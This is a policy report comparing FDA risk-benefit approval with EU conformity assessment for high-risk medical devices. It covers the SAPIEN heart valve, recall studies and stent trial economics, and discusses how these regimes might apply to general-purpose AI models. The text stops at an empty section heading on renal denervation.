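# Risk-Benefit Approval and Conformity Assessment for General-Purpose AI

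## How medical devices are cleared for sale in the United States and Europe

Most governments require some form of assessment before a company may sell a product that could injure or kill people, and two forms are common. In *risk-benefit approval*, a regulator permits sale only after judging that the product's expected benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use. In *conformity assessment*, the maker or an outside body checks the product and its maker against requirements set in advance. Governments are now choosing between the two, or mixing them, for the most capable AI models. Neither has been used much for AI, so most of the evidence on how they perform has to come from other industries.

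Medical devices provide the best evidence for comparing the two regimes because, unlike in most comparisons between regulators, the same products went through both at the same time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses risk-benefit approval for the riskiest devices. In Europe, a device goes on sale with a CE mark, which shows that it has passed a conformity assessment. Of 309 devices that investigators traced for a study in the *BMJ*, 206 reached both markets, and 129 of those reached Europe first, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Safety Issues Compared for Devices First Approved in Europe*. The comparison is still imperfect, because makers choose where to apply first and the two regimes differ in several ways at once.

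### One heart valve in the United States

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III is for devices that sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury, such as the Edwards SAPIEN, an artificial aortic valve that doctors thread through an artery in the leg and expand inside the diseased valve. A new class III device normally needs *premarket approval* (PMA), for which the maker has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

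Edwards Lifesciences, the valve's maker, first needed permission to test it on people. In the US, this permission is an investigational device exemption from the FDA (Hulstaert, Neyt and colleagues, *Pre-market Clinical Evaluations of Innovative High-Risk Medical Devices in Europe*, 2012). According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2011), the first feasibility study enrolled five patients from January 2005 and stopped after three deaths, a stroke and two valves that slipped out of position. Edwards changed the device, the study design and the training of doctors, and began a second study that December. In March 2007, Edwards announced that the FDA had given conditional permission for a *pivotal* trial, the large trial that determines whether an application succeeds. The first patients entered it that May.

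The part of the trial that decided this application enrolled 358 patients whom surgeons had judged inoperable. Half were randomly assigned to get the valve and half to get standard care, which for most meant stretching the old valve with a balloon. After a year, 30.7% of the valve group had died, against 49.7% of the others. Strokes were more common with the valve, at 11.2% against 4.5%, and more than half of the valve group suffered bleeding or damage to blood vessels. Per hundred patients, the valve group had about nineteen fewer deaths in the first year and about seven more strokes. Edwards also ran laboratory tests based on an international standard for heart valves, including 200 million cycles on a wear-testing machine, so a risk-benefit approval includes some checking against standards.

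FDA's *PMA Review Process* divides the review of an application into four stages. First, staff take up to 45 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. Specialists then examine the laboratory, animal and clinical data, write to the company about gaps, audit the trial records and may inspect the factory. For the first device of its kind, the agency generally convenes a public meeting of outside experts. Finally, the agency approves the application, refuses it, or tells the company what else approval would require. The review is supposed to take 180 days from filing, but a company that sends in significant new data can add up to 180 more. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) cites a consultant's count of 31 applications that took 513 days on average.

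The panel on the SAPIEN valve met on 20 July 2011. It voted 7 to 3 that the valve was safe for the proposed patients, 9 to 1 that it was effective, and 9 to 0, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. At least two of the three members who voted against its safety must therefore still have judged the benefits greater than the risks. Adding a risk-benefit judgement to a list of requirements lets reviewers favour a product that falls short on one count but is still better than the alternative. For these patients, the alternative was a one-in-two chance of dying within the year.

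The FDA approved the valve on 2 November 2011, but only for patients whom a cardiac surgeon had found inoperable. Regulators judge a product's risks and benefits against its *intended use*, which is the purpose and the users for which its maker submits it. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) explains that American makers state this at two levels, the device's general function and its "indications for use", meaning the conditions, patients and settings it is for. The restriction to inoperable patients mattered because stronger patients could have had open-heart surgery instead, so the nineteen-for-seven trade would not apply to them. The FDA also required Edwards to follow the trial's survivors for five years and to study strokes in a new group, for which the agency calculated a sample of 1,100 patients.

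Premarket approval was usually less rigorous than the SAPIEN case suggests. Kramer and colleagues report that only 27% of 123 studies supporting heart devices approved this way between 2000 and 2007 were randomised, and that about two thirds of the applications relied on a single study.

### The same valve in Europe

The valve had been available in Europe for four years by then. Edwards Lifesciences (2007) announced the valve's CE mark on 5 September 2007, after almost 500 implants in trials and feasibility studies. The American pivotal trial had begun four months earlier.

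*Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993), issued by the Council of the European Communities, set the European rules, which the EU replaced with stricter ones from 2017. The maker first stated the device's intended purpose on the label, in the instructions or in its advertising. The purpose and design determined which of four risk classes the device belonged to, with class III the highest, as in the United States. The device then had to meet *essential requirements* for safety and performance, which were written in general terms and left the engineering detail to standards.

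A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that supplies such detail. Two private organisations, CEN and Cenelec, wrote these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission had listed a standard in the EU's official journal, national authorities had to presume that a device built to it met the matching essential requirement. Makers did not have to follow the standards, but they had to explain more if they proved compliance another way.

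For a class III device, the maker next applied to a *notified body*, an organisation, usually private, that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The maker chose the body, paid it and agreed the timetable with it. Under the most comprehensive procedure, the notified body audited the company's whole system for designing, making and inspecting its products, and examined the device's design. The main alternative was for the body to examine a representative specimen and then check that production matched it. Either procedure led to a renewable certificate, valid for up to five years. According to FAMHP, the Belgian medicines regulator, the maker could then print the CE mark on its product, followed by four digits that identify the notified body. For devices in the lowest class, the maker generally certified itself, without an outside assessor.

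In the EU, no government agency reviewed an ordinary class III device before sale. Once the device had the CE mark, member states could not keep it off their markets unless they found that it endangered health, in which case they had to act and tell the Commission why.

The clinical evidence was thin. The directive let makers rely on published studies of a similar device if they could show equivalence. An amendment in force from March 2010, too late for SAPIEN, made new clinical investigations the default for implants and class III devices, though makers could still justify relying on existing data. Hulstaert and colleagues gathered from regulators and unpublished reports that European trials before sale typically had fewer than 100 patients and no comparison group, so Edwards's 500 implants was a large number by European standards. They had trouble finding out more, as three large notified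 bodies did not answer a simple questionnaire from Belgian authorities about patient numbers and trial designs. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, could not see what notified bodies had relied on either, so they used Austrian reimbursement assessments instead. Later the research consortium CORE-MD (2024) searched the literature on 71 high-risk heart devices and found none with a randomised trial published before its CE mark, though there may have been unpublished trials that outsiders could not check.

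Later sales in Europe did not fill this gap in the evidence. Edwards estimated that doctors had implanted 7,054 of the valves commercially before the American decision, over half of them in patients enrolled in a trial or registry. FDA reviewers found these results very hard to interpret. The European studies had no concurrent control group, and their method of selecting patients could overstate a patient's risk up to threefold, so many of those treated may have been operable. A randomised trial of 358 people could answer the question that these implants left open.

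### Clearance by equivalence

The FDA does not weigh benefits against risks for most new medical devices sold in the United States. Kramer and colleagues reported in 2012 that about two thirds of newly marketed devices were exempt from FDA evaluation and about 1% went through full premarket approval. The remainder, a little under a third, came through other routes, by far the largest of which is *510(k) clearance*.

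To get 510(k) clearance, a maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. This often requires no clinical trial. Reviewers compare the new device with the predicate and do not reassess whether the predicate benefits patients. The *De Novo* route is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The FDA defines a new device type and sets "special controls" for it, such as particular tests or labelling, and later makers can use the first device as their predicate. De Novo devices make up a small share of the market, which is included in that last third.

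High-risk devices did not always have their benefits weighed either. Kramer and colleagues cite figures from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Between 2003 and 2007 the FDA received 217 original applications for premarket approval, the procedure meant for the highest-risk devices (class III), and approved 78% of them, or about 170. Over the same years it cleared more class III submissions, 228, through 510(k), on the basis of their similarity to older devices.

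European law also required notified bodies to consider benefit. One of the essential requirements set by the Council of the European Communities was that any risks be "acceptable risks when weighed against the benefits to the patient". But notified bodies usually had no controlled trial from which to estimate the benefit.

### What actually differed

The terms "the American system" and "the European system" each cover three separate things: the test, who applies it, and whether the maker has to show effectiveness.

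| Route | What the maker must show | Who decides | Must it show effectiveness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMA (US, class III) | Benefits outweigh risks for a stated use | FDA | Yes |
| 510(k) (US, mostly class II) | Substantial equivalence to a device on sale | FDA | Not directly |
| De Novo (US, new device types of low or moderate risk) | Controls are enough to assure safety and effectiveness | FDA | Yes, often on lighter evidence |
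| CE mark, class III, before 2017 | Essential requirements met, including acceptable risk | Notified body that the maker chose | No, safety and performance |
| CE mark, class I, before 2017 | Essential requirements met | Usually the maker | No, safety and performance |

Effectiveness is easy to confuse with performance. A valve *performs* if it opens, closes and stays in place as its maker claims, and it is *effective* if patients are better off for having it. Engineers can establish performance with a small group of patients, but establishing effectiveness usually requires a comparison with people who got something else. Hulstaert and colleagues point out that if 5% or 10% of patients die within 30 days of receiving this kind of valve, nobody can tell whether that rate is high or low without knowing how similar patients fare untreated.

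In Europe, the decision belongs to a notified body, a business whose client is the company it assesses. About eighty notified bodies served 31 countries in 2012, some with a staff of two or three, and national authorities knew that a company could shop for a lenient one. American makers also pay fees to the FDA, but a maker who dislikes its decision cannot go to another agency. Industry preferred the European arrangement. Kramer and colleagues thought the industry surveys they reviewed were poorly done, but in one of them 85% of industry leaders called the European process predictable, while 22% said the same of the FDA. Predictability is an advantage of writing requirements down in advance, and it would remain if a public agency did the checking.

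The three can vary independently. Under 510(k), a public agency applies a test that involves little weighing of benefits against risks, and a legislature could require private assessors to insist on randomised trials. But SAPIEN's routes to market in the United States and Europe differed in all three respects, as did those of most class III devices sold in both places. If devices from one market turn out to have failed more often, the comparison alone will not show whether the cause was a weak test or a compromised assessor.

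A *recall* is the correction or removal of a product already on the market because of a defect or danger. It can mean a new label or a software fix as well as the removal of implants from sale. Of 3,510 American device recalls between 2005 and 2009, the Government Accountability Office classed 4% as high-risk. A *safety alert* is a notice to doctors or patients about a hazard, and the product may well stay on sale. Researchers who reviewed British records for 2006 to 2010 found 2,124 notices from manufacturers and 447 alerts from the regulator, covering 197 devices that makers had withdrawn or recalled. *Post-market surveillance* is the collection of evidence on safety and performance after a product is on sale, through incident reports, patient registries or studies like the two that the FDA demanded of Edwards. Recalls and alerts both depend on someone noticing a problem, so a regime with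 poor surveillance will record fewer recalls than its products' defects warrant.

### From heart valves to AI models

A *general-purpose AI model* can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Anthropic's Claude is one example. Sandalow and colleagues note that the FDA uses Claude in Elsa, a chatbot that helps staff read, write and summarise documents. Other customers use Claude to write software. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. An unchanged model can lose this status within a year as more capable models appear.

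General-purpose AI models have no single intended use, but every procedure described above starts from an intended use. The FDA's jurisdiction over software depends on it. Sandalow and colleagues explain that a program that transcribes a doctor's notes probably falls outside device law, but if the same program starts to suggest diagnoses, the agency may regulate that function as a medical device. SAPIEN's reviewers could weigh deaths against strokes because they knew who the patients were and what would happen to them without the device. A model that drafts letters, answers medical questions and looks for security flaws in code would need a separate calculation for each use, and many of its uses are discovered only after release. Conformity assessment depends less on an overall weighing of risks and benefits, but it still needs requirements, and under the 1993 directive these applied in light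 of the device's intended purpose.

AI models also change quickly. The valve that the FDA approved in 2011 was the same valve that Edwards had been selling abroad since 2007. Enrolling patients for its pivotal trial took 22 months. In that time, a frontier AI developer would have replaced its product more than once and adjusted it between versions. The FDA has a partial answer for AI in medical devices, the *predetermined change control plan*. In the original application, the maker describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them, and it can then make those updates without a new review. The updates must stay within the device's intended use, a limit that a general-purpose model doesn't have.

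## Recalls of devices approved in Europe first and in America first

Americans usually waited about three years longer than Europeans for the riskiest new devices, and devices that went on sale in Europe first had more recalls and safety alerts than those that went on sale in America first. Several studies support the finding about waiting times, but the evidence on recalls and alerts comes mainly from one study.

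### The BMJ study

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Of these, 245 were for the heart and blood vessels, 36 for bones and joints, and 28 for the nervous system. Europe had no public register of devices, so the researchers compiled their list from press releases and financial filings, according to TechNewsLit (2016). That method favours devices that companies thought worth announcing. The researchers then searched American, British and German records up to January 2016 for recalls, safety notices and software updates that corrected a fault.

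The researchers grouped the devices by whether Europe or the United States approved them first. The FDA approved 77 of them before they got their CE mark. The remaining 232 formed the "EU first" group, of which only 129 later reached the American market. The other 103 had a CE mark but no FDA approval, and NeuroNews International's *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA* confirms that the researchers counted such devices as EU first. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 EU-first devices (27%) had had an alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 that the FDA approved first (14%).

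These percentages ignore how long each device had been on sale, which ranged from about five years to eleven, and older devices have had more time to go wrong. The researchers therefore also calculated a *hazard ratio*. The hazard is the rate at which devices with no previous alert or recall get their first one, and the hazard ratio is the rate for devices approved first in Europe divided by the rate for those approved first in the United States. After adjustment, the ratio was 2.9. If a device approved first in the United States had a 2% chance of its first alert or recall in a given year, a similar device approved first in Europe would have had a chance of just under 6%. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.4 to 6.2, largely because only 11 devices in the American group had any alert or recall. For recalls alone, the ratio was 4.6.

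Adjusting for time, therapeutic category, regulatory pathway and company size widened the gap, which was less than twofold in the raw percentages. Part of the reason may be that 103 of the devices had no FDA approval. American records would contain no recalls of them, so their histories probably look cleaner than they were. The statistical model included a separate term for devices approved only in the EU, so the 2.9 should compare the 129 devices that reached America second with the 77 that started there. That comparison is fairer than the raw one because every device in it eventually satisfied both regimes.

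Doctors had little published evidence for choosing among these devices. The researchers rated 75 of the 309 as "major innovations", meaning they were the first of their class, used new technology, came with new claims of safety or effectiveness, or were for a new group of patients. Journals had published pivotal trial results for only 37 of the 75. The share was 7% one year after approval and 37% after five years.

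### How much longer Americans waited

The gap between European and American approval depended on the American route. Among the devices in the *BMJ* study that reached both markets, the median gap was one month for those that went through 510(k) clearance and 36.3 months for those that needed a new premarket approval, according to TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*. Other comparisons of approval dates give similar figures. *Pre-Marketing Authorization of New Medical Devices in the European Union* gives a median of 2.42 years for 201 devices. The Boston Consulting Group's *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012), which American and European trade associations sponsored, gives a median of 35 months and a mean of 43 for devices with premarket approval. Wild and colleagues put the lag at three to seven years for the heart devices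 they examined.

Lower-risk devices often reached Americans before Europeans. Kramer and colleagues describe an industry study of 105 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) without asking for new clinical data, 65 of which reached the American market first. OrthoBuzz (2016) points out that the orthopaedic devices in the *BMJ* study were also approved faster in the United States than in Europe.

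Studies disagree much more about how long approval takes, because they start and stop the clock at different points. Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), in *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, surveyed 204 device companies with support from industry and venture-capital associations. Companies with high-risk devices reported an average of 54 months from first contact with the FDA to approval, against 11 months in Europe. An FDA spokesman called this comparing "apples to oranges" because companies approach the FDA earlier in development, according to FDAnews' *FDA Slams Study That Accuses It of Stifling Device Innovation* (2010). Only about 20% of the companies contacted replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also said that their devices, including lower-risk ones, reached Americans two years later on average than patients elsewhere,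 a smaller gap that does not depend on when companies first contacted regulators.

Basu and Hassenplug (2012), both FDA employees, got the opposite result in *Patient Access to Medical Devices*. They measured the time from a company's application for approval to an insurer's or health service's agreement to pay. Five high-risk devices took an average of 15.3 months in the United States, 26.3 in France and 30.8 in Italy. A CE mark let a company sell its device, but the public systems that covered most Europeans then made their own assessment, often requiring at least as much evidence as the FDA. In effect, Europe also tested for effectiveness, but the payers did this after approval.

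Five devices is a small sample. Gaffney (2012) reports in *Study: US Beats EU in Speed to Market* that one of them, a pacemaker, took 73.4 months in Italy. Without it, the Italian average would be about 20 months, still longer than the American one. Basu and Hassenplug acknowledge that patients who could pay for a device themselves might get it as soon as it had its CE mark.

A bigger problem is that they don't count the time spent on the trial. Critics raised this in *Patient Access to Medical Devices* (Smith, Nexon and Hassenplug, 2012), an exchange of letters to which Hassenplug contributed. The FDA required evidence that a high-risk device was effective, and companies needed time to produce it before they could apply. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) measured that time for 27 devices that the agency had given priority.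 The median pivotal trial lasted three years and the median FDA review one year and three months. For the first approval of the SAPIEN valve, the trial took 1,492 days and the review 366.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makower and colleagues (industry-supported) | First contact with the regulator or assessor | Approval | 54 months | 11 months |
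| BCG (industry-sponsored) | Application | Approval | 20.4 months | 3.4 months |
| Basu and Hassenplug (FDA staff) | Application | Agreement to pay | 15.3 months | France 26.3, Italy 30.8 months |
| Rising and Moscovitch (Pew Charitable Trusts) | Start of pivotal trial | Approval | 56 months (median) | Not measured |

BCG attributed 52% of the 43-month gap it reported to the period before FDA review, but its figures imply a larger share. If reviews took 20.4 months in the United States and 3.4 in Europe, the FDA could have cut only 17 months from the gap by reviewing applications as fast as notified bodies did. The other 26 months, or 60%, came before companies applied to the FDA. Some of that time went on trials, and some reflects companies' decisions to try Europe first.

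### Recall rates by American route

The *BMJ* study measures safety by recalls and alerts, so its value depends on how well these track harm. Two American studies of recalls seem to contradict each other. Zuckerman and colleagues (2011), whose results Kramer and colleagues summarise, examined 113 high-risk recalls between 2005 and 2009. In 80 of them (71%), the device had 510(k) clearance, which often requires no clinical trial. This seems to be evidence that lighter review lets more dangerous devices through.

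Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, counted the devices on the market as well as the recalls. They included every device that the FDA cleared through 510(k) or gave an original premarket approval between 2008 and 2017, and followed each one to the end of 2019. A class I recall is the most serious kind, although class I devices are the least risky.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
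|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a class I recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |

After allowing for time on the market, the researchers estimated that the hazard of a class I recall was 7.3 times as high for devices with premarket approval as for 510(k) devices. For recalls of every kind taken together, it was 2.7 times as high.

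Zuckerman's finding and Dubin's can both be true because the FDA clears far more devices through 510(k) than it grants premarket approval. Dubin's data included 91 times as many 510(k) devices, so they made up 216 of the 232 devices (93%) with a class I recall, the most serious kind, even though an individual device with premarket approval was much more likely to have one.

Neither result shows which kind of review works better. The FDA requires premarket approval for devices that are dangerous if they fail, and it more often orders follow-up studies of these devices, which find faults. A pacemaker that passed an excellent review could therefore still have a higher recall rate than a powered wheelchair that passed a poor one.

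The ranking also depends on what counts as one device. A company that changes a device with premarket approval files a supplement, and the FDA lists any resulting recall under the original approval. A significant change to a 510(k) device requires a new application, which counts as a new device. One premarket approval can therefore have recalls from many versions of a device. Dubin and colleagues cite studies in which the median number of supplements per device ranged from 6.5 to 50. An earlier study by Somberg and colleagues found nearly 6,000 devices with premarket approval over nine years, probably because it counted supplements. Of these, 0.45% had a class I recall, and devices with 510(k) clearance were twice as likely to have one. Dubin and colleagues left supplements out because the FDA treats them as modifications of an existing device. Neither count is clearly right, because some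 supplements change only a label and others amount to a redesign.

OrthoBuzz sets the *BMJ* result beside another estimate, that 510(k) devices were 11.5 times as likely to be recalled as devices that had taken the longer FDA route. Dubin and colleagues object that this figure is based only on recalls by the twenty largest companies and that it probably includes supplements too.

Recall rates also vary widely between types of device on the same route. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found that 6.2% of the 3,194 plastic surgery devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023 were recalled, compared with 11.4% of the 45,182 other devices. In Dubin's data, which included the few devices with premarket approval, the share recalled ranged from 2.6% in physical medicine to 16.1% in radiology. This sixfold difference under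 a single regulator is twice the size of the difference that Hwang and colleagues estimated between devices approved first in Europe and those approved first in America, so a comparison of two regimes can easily go wrong if the mix of devices differs.

### What recalls miss

Recall counts depend heavily on reporting. Thompson and Heneghan reported in the *BMJ* in 2011 that safety notices from manufacturers in Britain had risen from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010. Devices cannot have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so most of the rise must come from changes in what companies reported and what the regulator published.

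Many recalls also have causes that no trial would have revealed. In *EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment*, BCG consultants Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall (2011) attributed 54% of serious European recalls to problems such as bad manufacturing, faulty supplies, poor sterilisation or wrong labels, which stricter review before sale could not have prevented. The American figure was 55%. Each recall counts once, whether it covers a handful of units or millions, and whether the company is correcting the size printed on a box or withdrawing a device already implanted in patients, as with DePuy's ASR hip.

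Davis and colleagues also produced the main result that conflicts with the *BMJ* study. They estimated about 21 serious recalls a year in each region between 2005 and 2009, and saw no sign that earlier approval had made European patients less safe. But they didn't know how many devices were on sale in Europe, so they could compare only totals, not rates. The European total was also rough. European authorities did not grade recalls by severity, so the consultants graded them from the text of the notices. They initially classed 102 as severe, but the FDA had put 27 of those in a lower class. After removing these and some others, they had 63, which they scaled up to 105 to allow for notices they had not examined.

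The most serious gap is that a useless device may give no one a reason to recall it. If an implant performs as designed but does nothing for the patient, no part has failed and there may be no incident to report. The FDA's effectiveness requirement is meant to keep such devices off the market. Kramer and colleagues describe a consultant's study of seven applications for premarket approval that the FDA rejected between 2002 and 2007. Five of the devices had been approved in Europe. The reasons for rejection included flawed trials, missing clinical data and results that were not statistically significant. Some of the five may have worked. Any that did not would be *false approvals*, products that do more harm than good, because patients took the risks of a procedure for no benefit, and a count of recalls could miss all of them.

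### Why devices approved first in Europe had more recalls

Differences in reporting probably do not explain the *BMJ* result. All 309 devices had a CE mark, so British and German authorities could have recorded faults in either group. The FDA's recall records did not cover devices sold only in Europe, or the early years of devices that reached America late. They would therefore miss some faults in the "EU first" group, making the gap look smaller than it was. The number of patients treated could also matter, because a fault is more likely to show up when more people use a device, and the study did not adjust for sales. But Hwang, citing research on sales by Matthew Grennan and colleagues, told TCTMD that European doctors tended to wait for trial results before using new devices. If so, devices approved first in Europe had fewer patients in their early years, and more of their faults would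 have gone unnoticed.

It is harder to rule out that riskier devices went to Europe first. A company that doubts its device would do well in a trial has a good reason to start where none is required. The researchers adjusted for therapeutic category and regulatory pathway, which should prevent the crudest mismatches, such as comparing a new kind of heart pump with a slightly altered bone screw. They did not list novelty among their adjustments, although they had rated every device for it. They also could not adjust for what a company privately knew about its product. The American group had only 11 alerts and recalls, which limits how much any adjustment could correct.

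BCG offered evidence against this explanation. Among recent premarket approvals with known CE-mark dates, it found only two devices that had a recall or safety problem between European and American approval. But BCG sampled only devices that the FDA had approved, so it excluded devices that failed in Europe and never won American approval, and those failures matter most for judging the European regime.

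Hwang and colleagues favour a third explanation, that Europe let devices onto the market earlier in their development. This is separate from how long the devices had been on sale, which the hazard ratio already takes into account. A company that can sell its first workable version will learn about some of the faults from customers, whereas one that has to run a large trial first may find them among a few hundred volunteers and fix them before the device goes on sale. Edwards did something like this in the United States when it redesigned the SAPIEN valve after three of the first five patients died.

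The second and third explanations have different implications for a particular device. If Europe attracted riskier products, an American review might not have made any one of them safer, but if Europe let products out too early, a required trial would have helped. The two are harder to separate for patients, because either way rules that required less evidence exposed Europeans to more faulty devices. The hazard ratio of 2.9 is reasonable evidence that this happened, though the true figure could be much lower or higher. Researchers still depend on it. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, published in 2025, repeats the finding and notes the lack of public European data that would allow a better test. It cites one notified body's reply that clinical data were commercially sensitive.

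Recalls also don't measure the benefit lost while a product that does more good than harm is kept off the market. The four-year wait for American approval did great harm to patients like those in the SAPIEN trial, where the valve group had nineteen fewer deaths per hundred in the first year. But the number of such patients is easy to overstate. BCG wrote that the valve could benefit about 75,000 Americans a year, its figure for everyone who had an aortic valve replaced. Those people were able to have surgery, and the FDA's 2011 approval covered only patients who were not.

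## Heart devices: what testing before sale costs and what it buys

That lost benefit is the *cost of delay*. When a regulator demands more testing, it makes fewer false approvals, but patients wait longer for products that work. Coronary stents, the SAPIEN valve and renal denervation (a treatment for high blood pressure) provide evidence on which effect is larger. All three went on sale in Europe before large American trials showed how well they worked.

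### Coronary stents

A coronary stent is a small mesh tube that holds open a narrowed heart artery. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, the economists Grennan and Town (2020) estimated how much testing stents should have before sale. They had monthly data on the stents that 372 American and 416 European hospitals used between 2004 and 2013 and the prices the hospitals paid.

On average, American doctors had 11 stents to choose from and European doctors had 39. Four fifths of the stents sold in Europe never reached the United States. The rest arrived there 10 months later than in Europe, or 17 months later if they were coated with a drug that inhibits scar tissue. In exchange, Americans got stents supported by more evidence. Grennan and Town found trials published before launch for 86% of the stents sold in the United States and 20% of those sold in Europe. Among stents with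 trials, the median total number of patients was 1,313 in the United States and 280 in Europe. Trials in both places typically followed patients for a year, so most of the extra time was spent recruiting more people.

Waiting for evidence is only worthwhile if doctors use it. Grennan and Town compared stents sold in Europe that were in American trials at the time with stents that were not. At launch, sales in both groups varied widely around each stent's own average, which suggests that doctors were about equally unsure of them. After two years, this variation had fallen by more than half for stents in American trials and by 15% for the rest. The difference between the two declines is not statistically significant, so this comparison is weak on its own. But they found no sign of learning about angioplasty balloons, which face similar testing in both regions, and some individual cases fit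 the idea that doctors learn from trials. Early results for a stent called CoStar were promising, but its European sales collapsed when a full American trial found it less effective than its rivals.

In an average month, 49% of the stents that European hospitals used were not yet available to Americans, so Hwang's remark to TCTMD that European doctors waited for such results is too strong for stents.

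In the model, doctors start with a rough idea of a new stent's quality, based on how much stents vary, and trial results make the estimate more exact. The arithmetic is easiest with *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of the estimate, because precisions from independent sources of evidence add up. Knowing only how much stents vary gives a precision of 10.4. The testing behind a CE mark adds 18.8, and each month of an American-style trial adds 1.61. The remaining uncertainty, as a standard deviation, is

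uncertainty = 1 / √(10.4 + 18.8 + 1.61 × extra months)

American trials had about 1,030 more patients than European ones and took nine months longer, so an extra month means roughly 115 more patients.

| Extra months of trial | Extra patients (approximate) | Precision | Uncertainty about quality | Average disappointment per stent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29.2 | 0.185 | $560 |
| 6 | 690 | 38.9 | 0.160 | $429 |
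| 12 | 1,380 | 48.5 | 0.144 | $348 |
| 18 | 2,070 | 58.2 | 0.131 | $292 |
| 24 | 2,760 | 67.8 | 0.121 | $252 |

The last column gives Grennan and Town's estimate of how far the stent a doctor picks falls short of what the doctor expected. This shortfall occurs even if the trials are unbiased, because doctors pick the stents that look best, and some look best only because of chance results in early tests. The dollar values assume that the average procedure is worth $5,000 to a patient. The first 690 extra patients reduce the shortfall by $131 per stent, but the last 690 reduce it by only $40. Each month of testing also delays patients' access to newer stents by a month, so at some point more testing stops being worthwhile.

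Grennan and Town put that point at 16 or 17 months of trial beyond what Europe required. They ran the model twice because trial costs might lead companies to drop some stents. If companies drop none, the best length is 17 months, and the total benefit to patients and companies is 6.3% higher than under European rules. If companies drop any stent whose expected profits would not cover an extra $1.6 million a month, the best length is 16 months and the gain is 3.9%. Grennan and Town could not statistically distinguish American policy from the optimum.

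Europe required too little testing by this measure, though the shortfall is smaller when the model includes American trial results, which were freely available to European doctors. The best length for an extra European trial then falls to between 6 and 13 months, and the gain falls to between 1.0% and 2.7%, with the lower figure not statistically different from zero. If the United States had relaxed its rules to match Europe's, the benefit to Europe would have fallen by 6.4%. Europe's light testing was therefore easier to defend while the FDA required more.

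These results would need adjustment before being applied to other products. If new stents varied half as much in quality, the best length in the model would be at most one extra month of testing. If they varied twice as much, it would be 18 or 19 months, with a gain of 10% to 13%. If doctors had no older stents to use instead, it would be seven or eight months, because patients would lose more by waiting. The $1.6 million a month comes from Makower and colleagues' industry-supported survey, and doubling that figure cuts the best length to seven months in the version of the model where costs deter companies.

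Learning after sale could replace some of the testing before it. Grennan and Town estimate that European doctors learned nothing measurable from ordinary use of stents, although the data cannot rule out learning at about a quarter of the rate in trials. Nobody was systematically linking the stents hospitals used to patients' outcomes. If doctors had learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, the best policy would have been to require no extra trials, and the total benefit would have been 15% to 18% higher.

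The model takes the supply of inventions as given, so it leaves out any stent that a company never designed because testing was too expensive. It also cannot measure the value of basic safety checks, because both regions required them.

### The aortic valve

Patients too ill for surgery had no good alternative to the SAPIEN valve, so waiting harmed them far more than it harmed people who needed a stent. The review *From an Unfolding Emergency Treatment to a Universal Shift in Therapy* reports the published results of the American trial, PARTNER. One-year mortality among inoperable patients was 30.7% with the valve and 50.7% with standard care (a point higher than in the FDA's figures). For every 1,000 such patients left without the valve, about 200 more would die within a year than if they had received it. With 179 people in each group, the 95% range for those additional deaths is roughly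 100 to 300.

The evidence that the valve saved lives came from the trial that Edwards ran to get American approval. The last patients entered it in about March 2009, so the one-year results were complete in about March 2010. That was 30 months into the 50-month delay between the CE mark in September 2007 and American approval in November 2011. Until then, nobody knew that inoperable patients were better off with the valve, so this death toll should not be applied to the whole delay. The remaining 20 months, which included the FDA's year-long review, are the hardest part to defend.

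If the FDA had accepted the European evidence in 2007, the trial might never have finished. Half of its patients had to accept standard care, and few people would agree to that if they could get the valve at another hospital. European patients did get early access, but their doctors had to rely on the American trial to find out whom the valve helped. *Devices and desires* (Cohen, 2013) reports that doctors had adopted the valve widely before the trial results and had not always used it in the right patients. Some patients could have had surgery instead. The other part of PARTNER compared the valve with surgery in 699 high-risk patients and found that survival was no worse with the valve. Those patients could avoid open-heart surgery, but early access did not save 200 lives per 1,000 among them.

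Adding a smaller set of results to those of the main trial lowers the estimate from 200 deaths avoided per 1,000 patients to about 130. *TAVI—thick on technology but thin on evidence* reports that the FDA asked for an extension of the trial because of methodological and ethical concerns. Among 90 more inoperable patients, one-year mortality was 34.3% with the valve and 21.6% without it. In such a small group, that difference could be due to chance. The contrast with the main trial is harder to explain by chance. It comes mostly from the untreated patients, who died at less than half the rate of those in the main trial and may have been healthier to begin with.

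The FDA's outside experts met on the date of these figures, and none voted that the risks outweighed the benefits. Later follow-up supports their judgment. *Transcatheter aortic valve replacement* reports that the valve group in the main trial still had lower mortality after five years.

### Renal denervation

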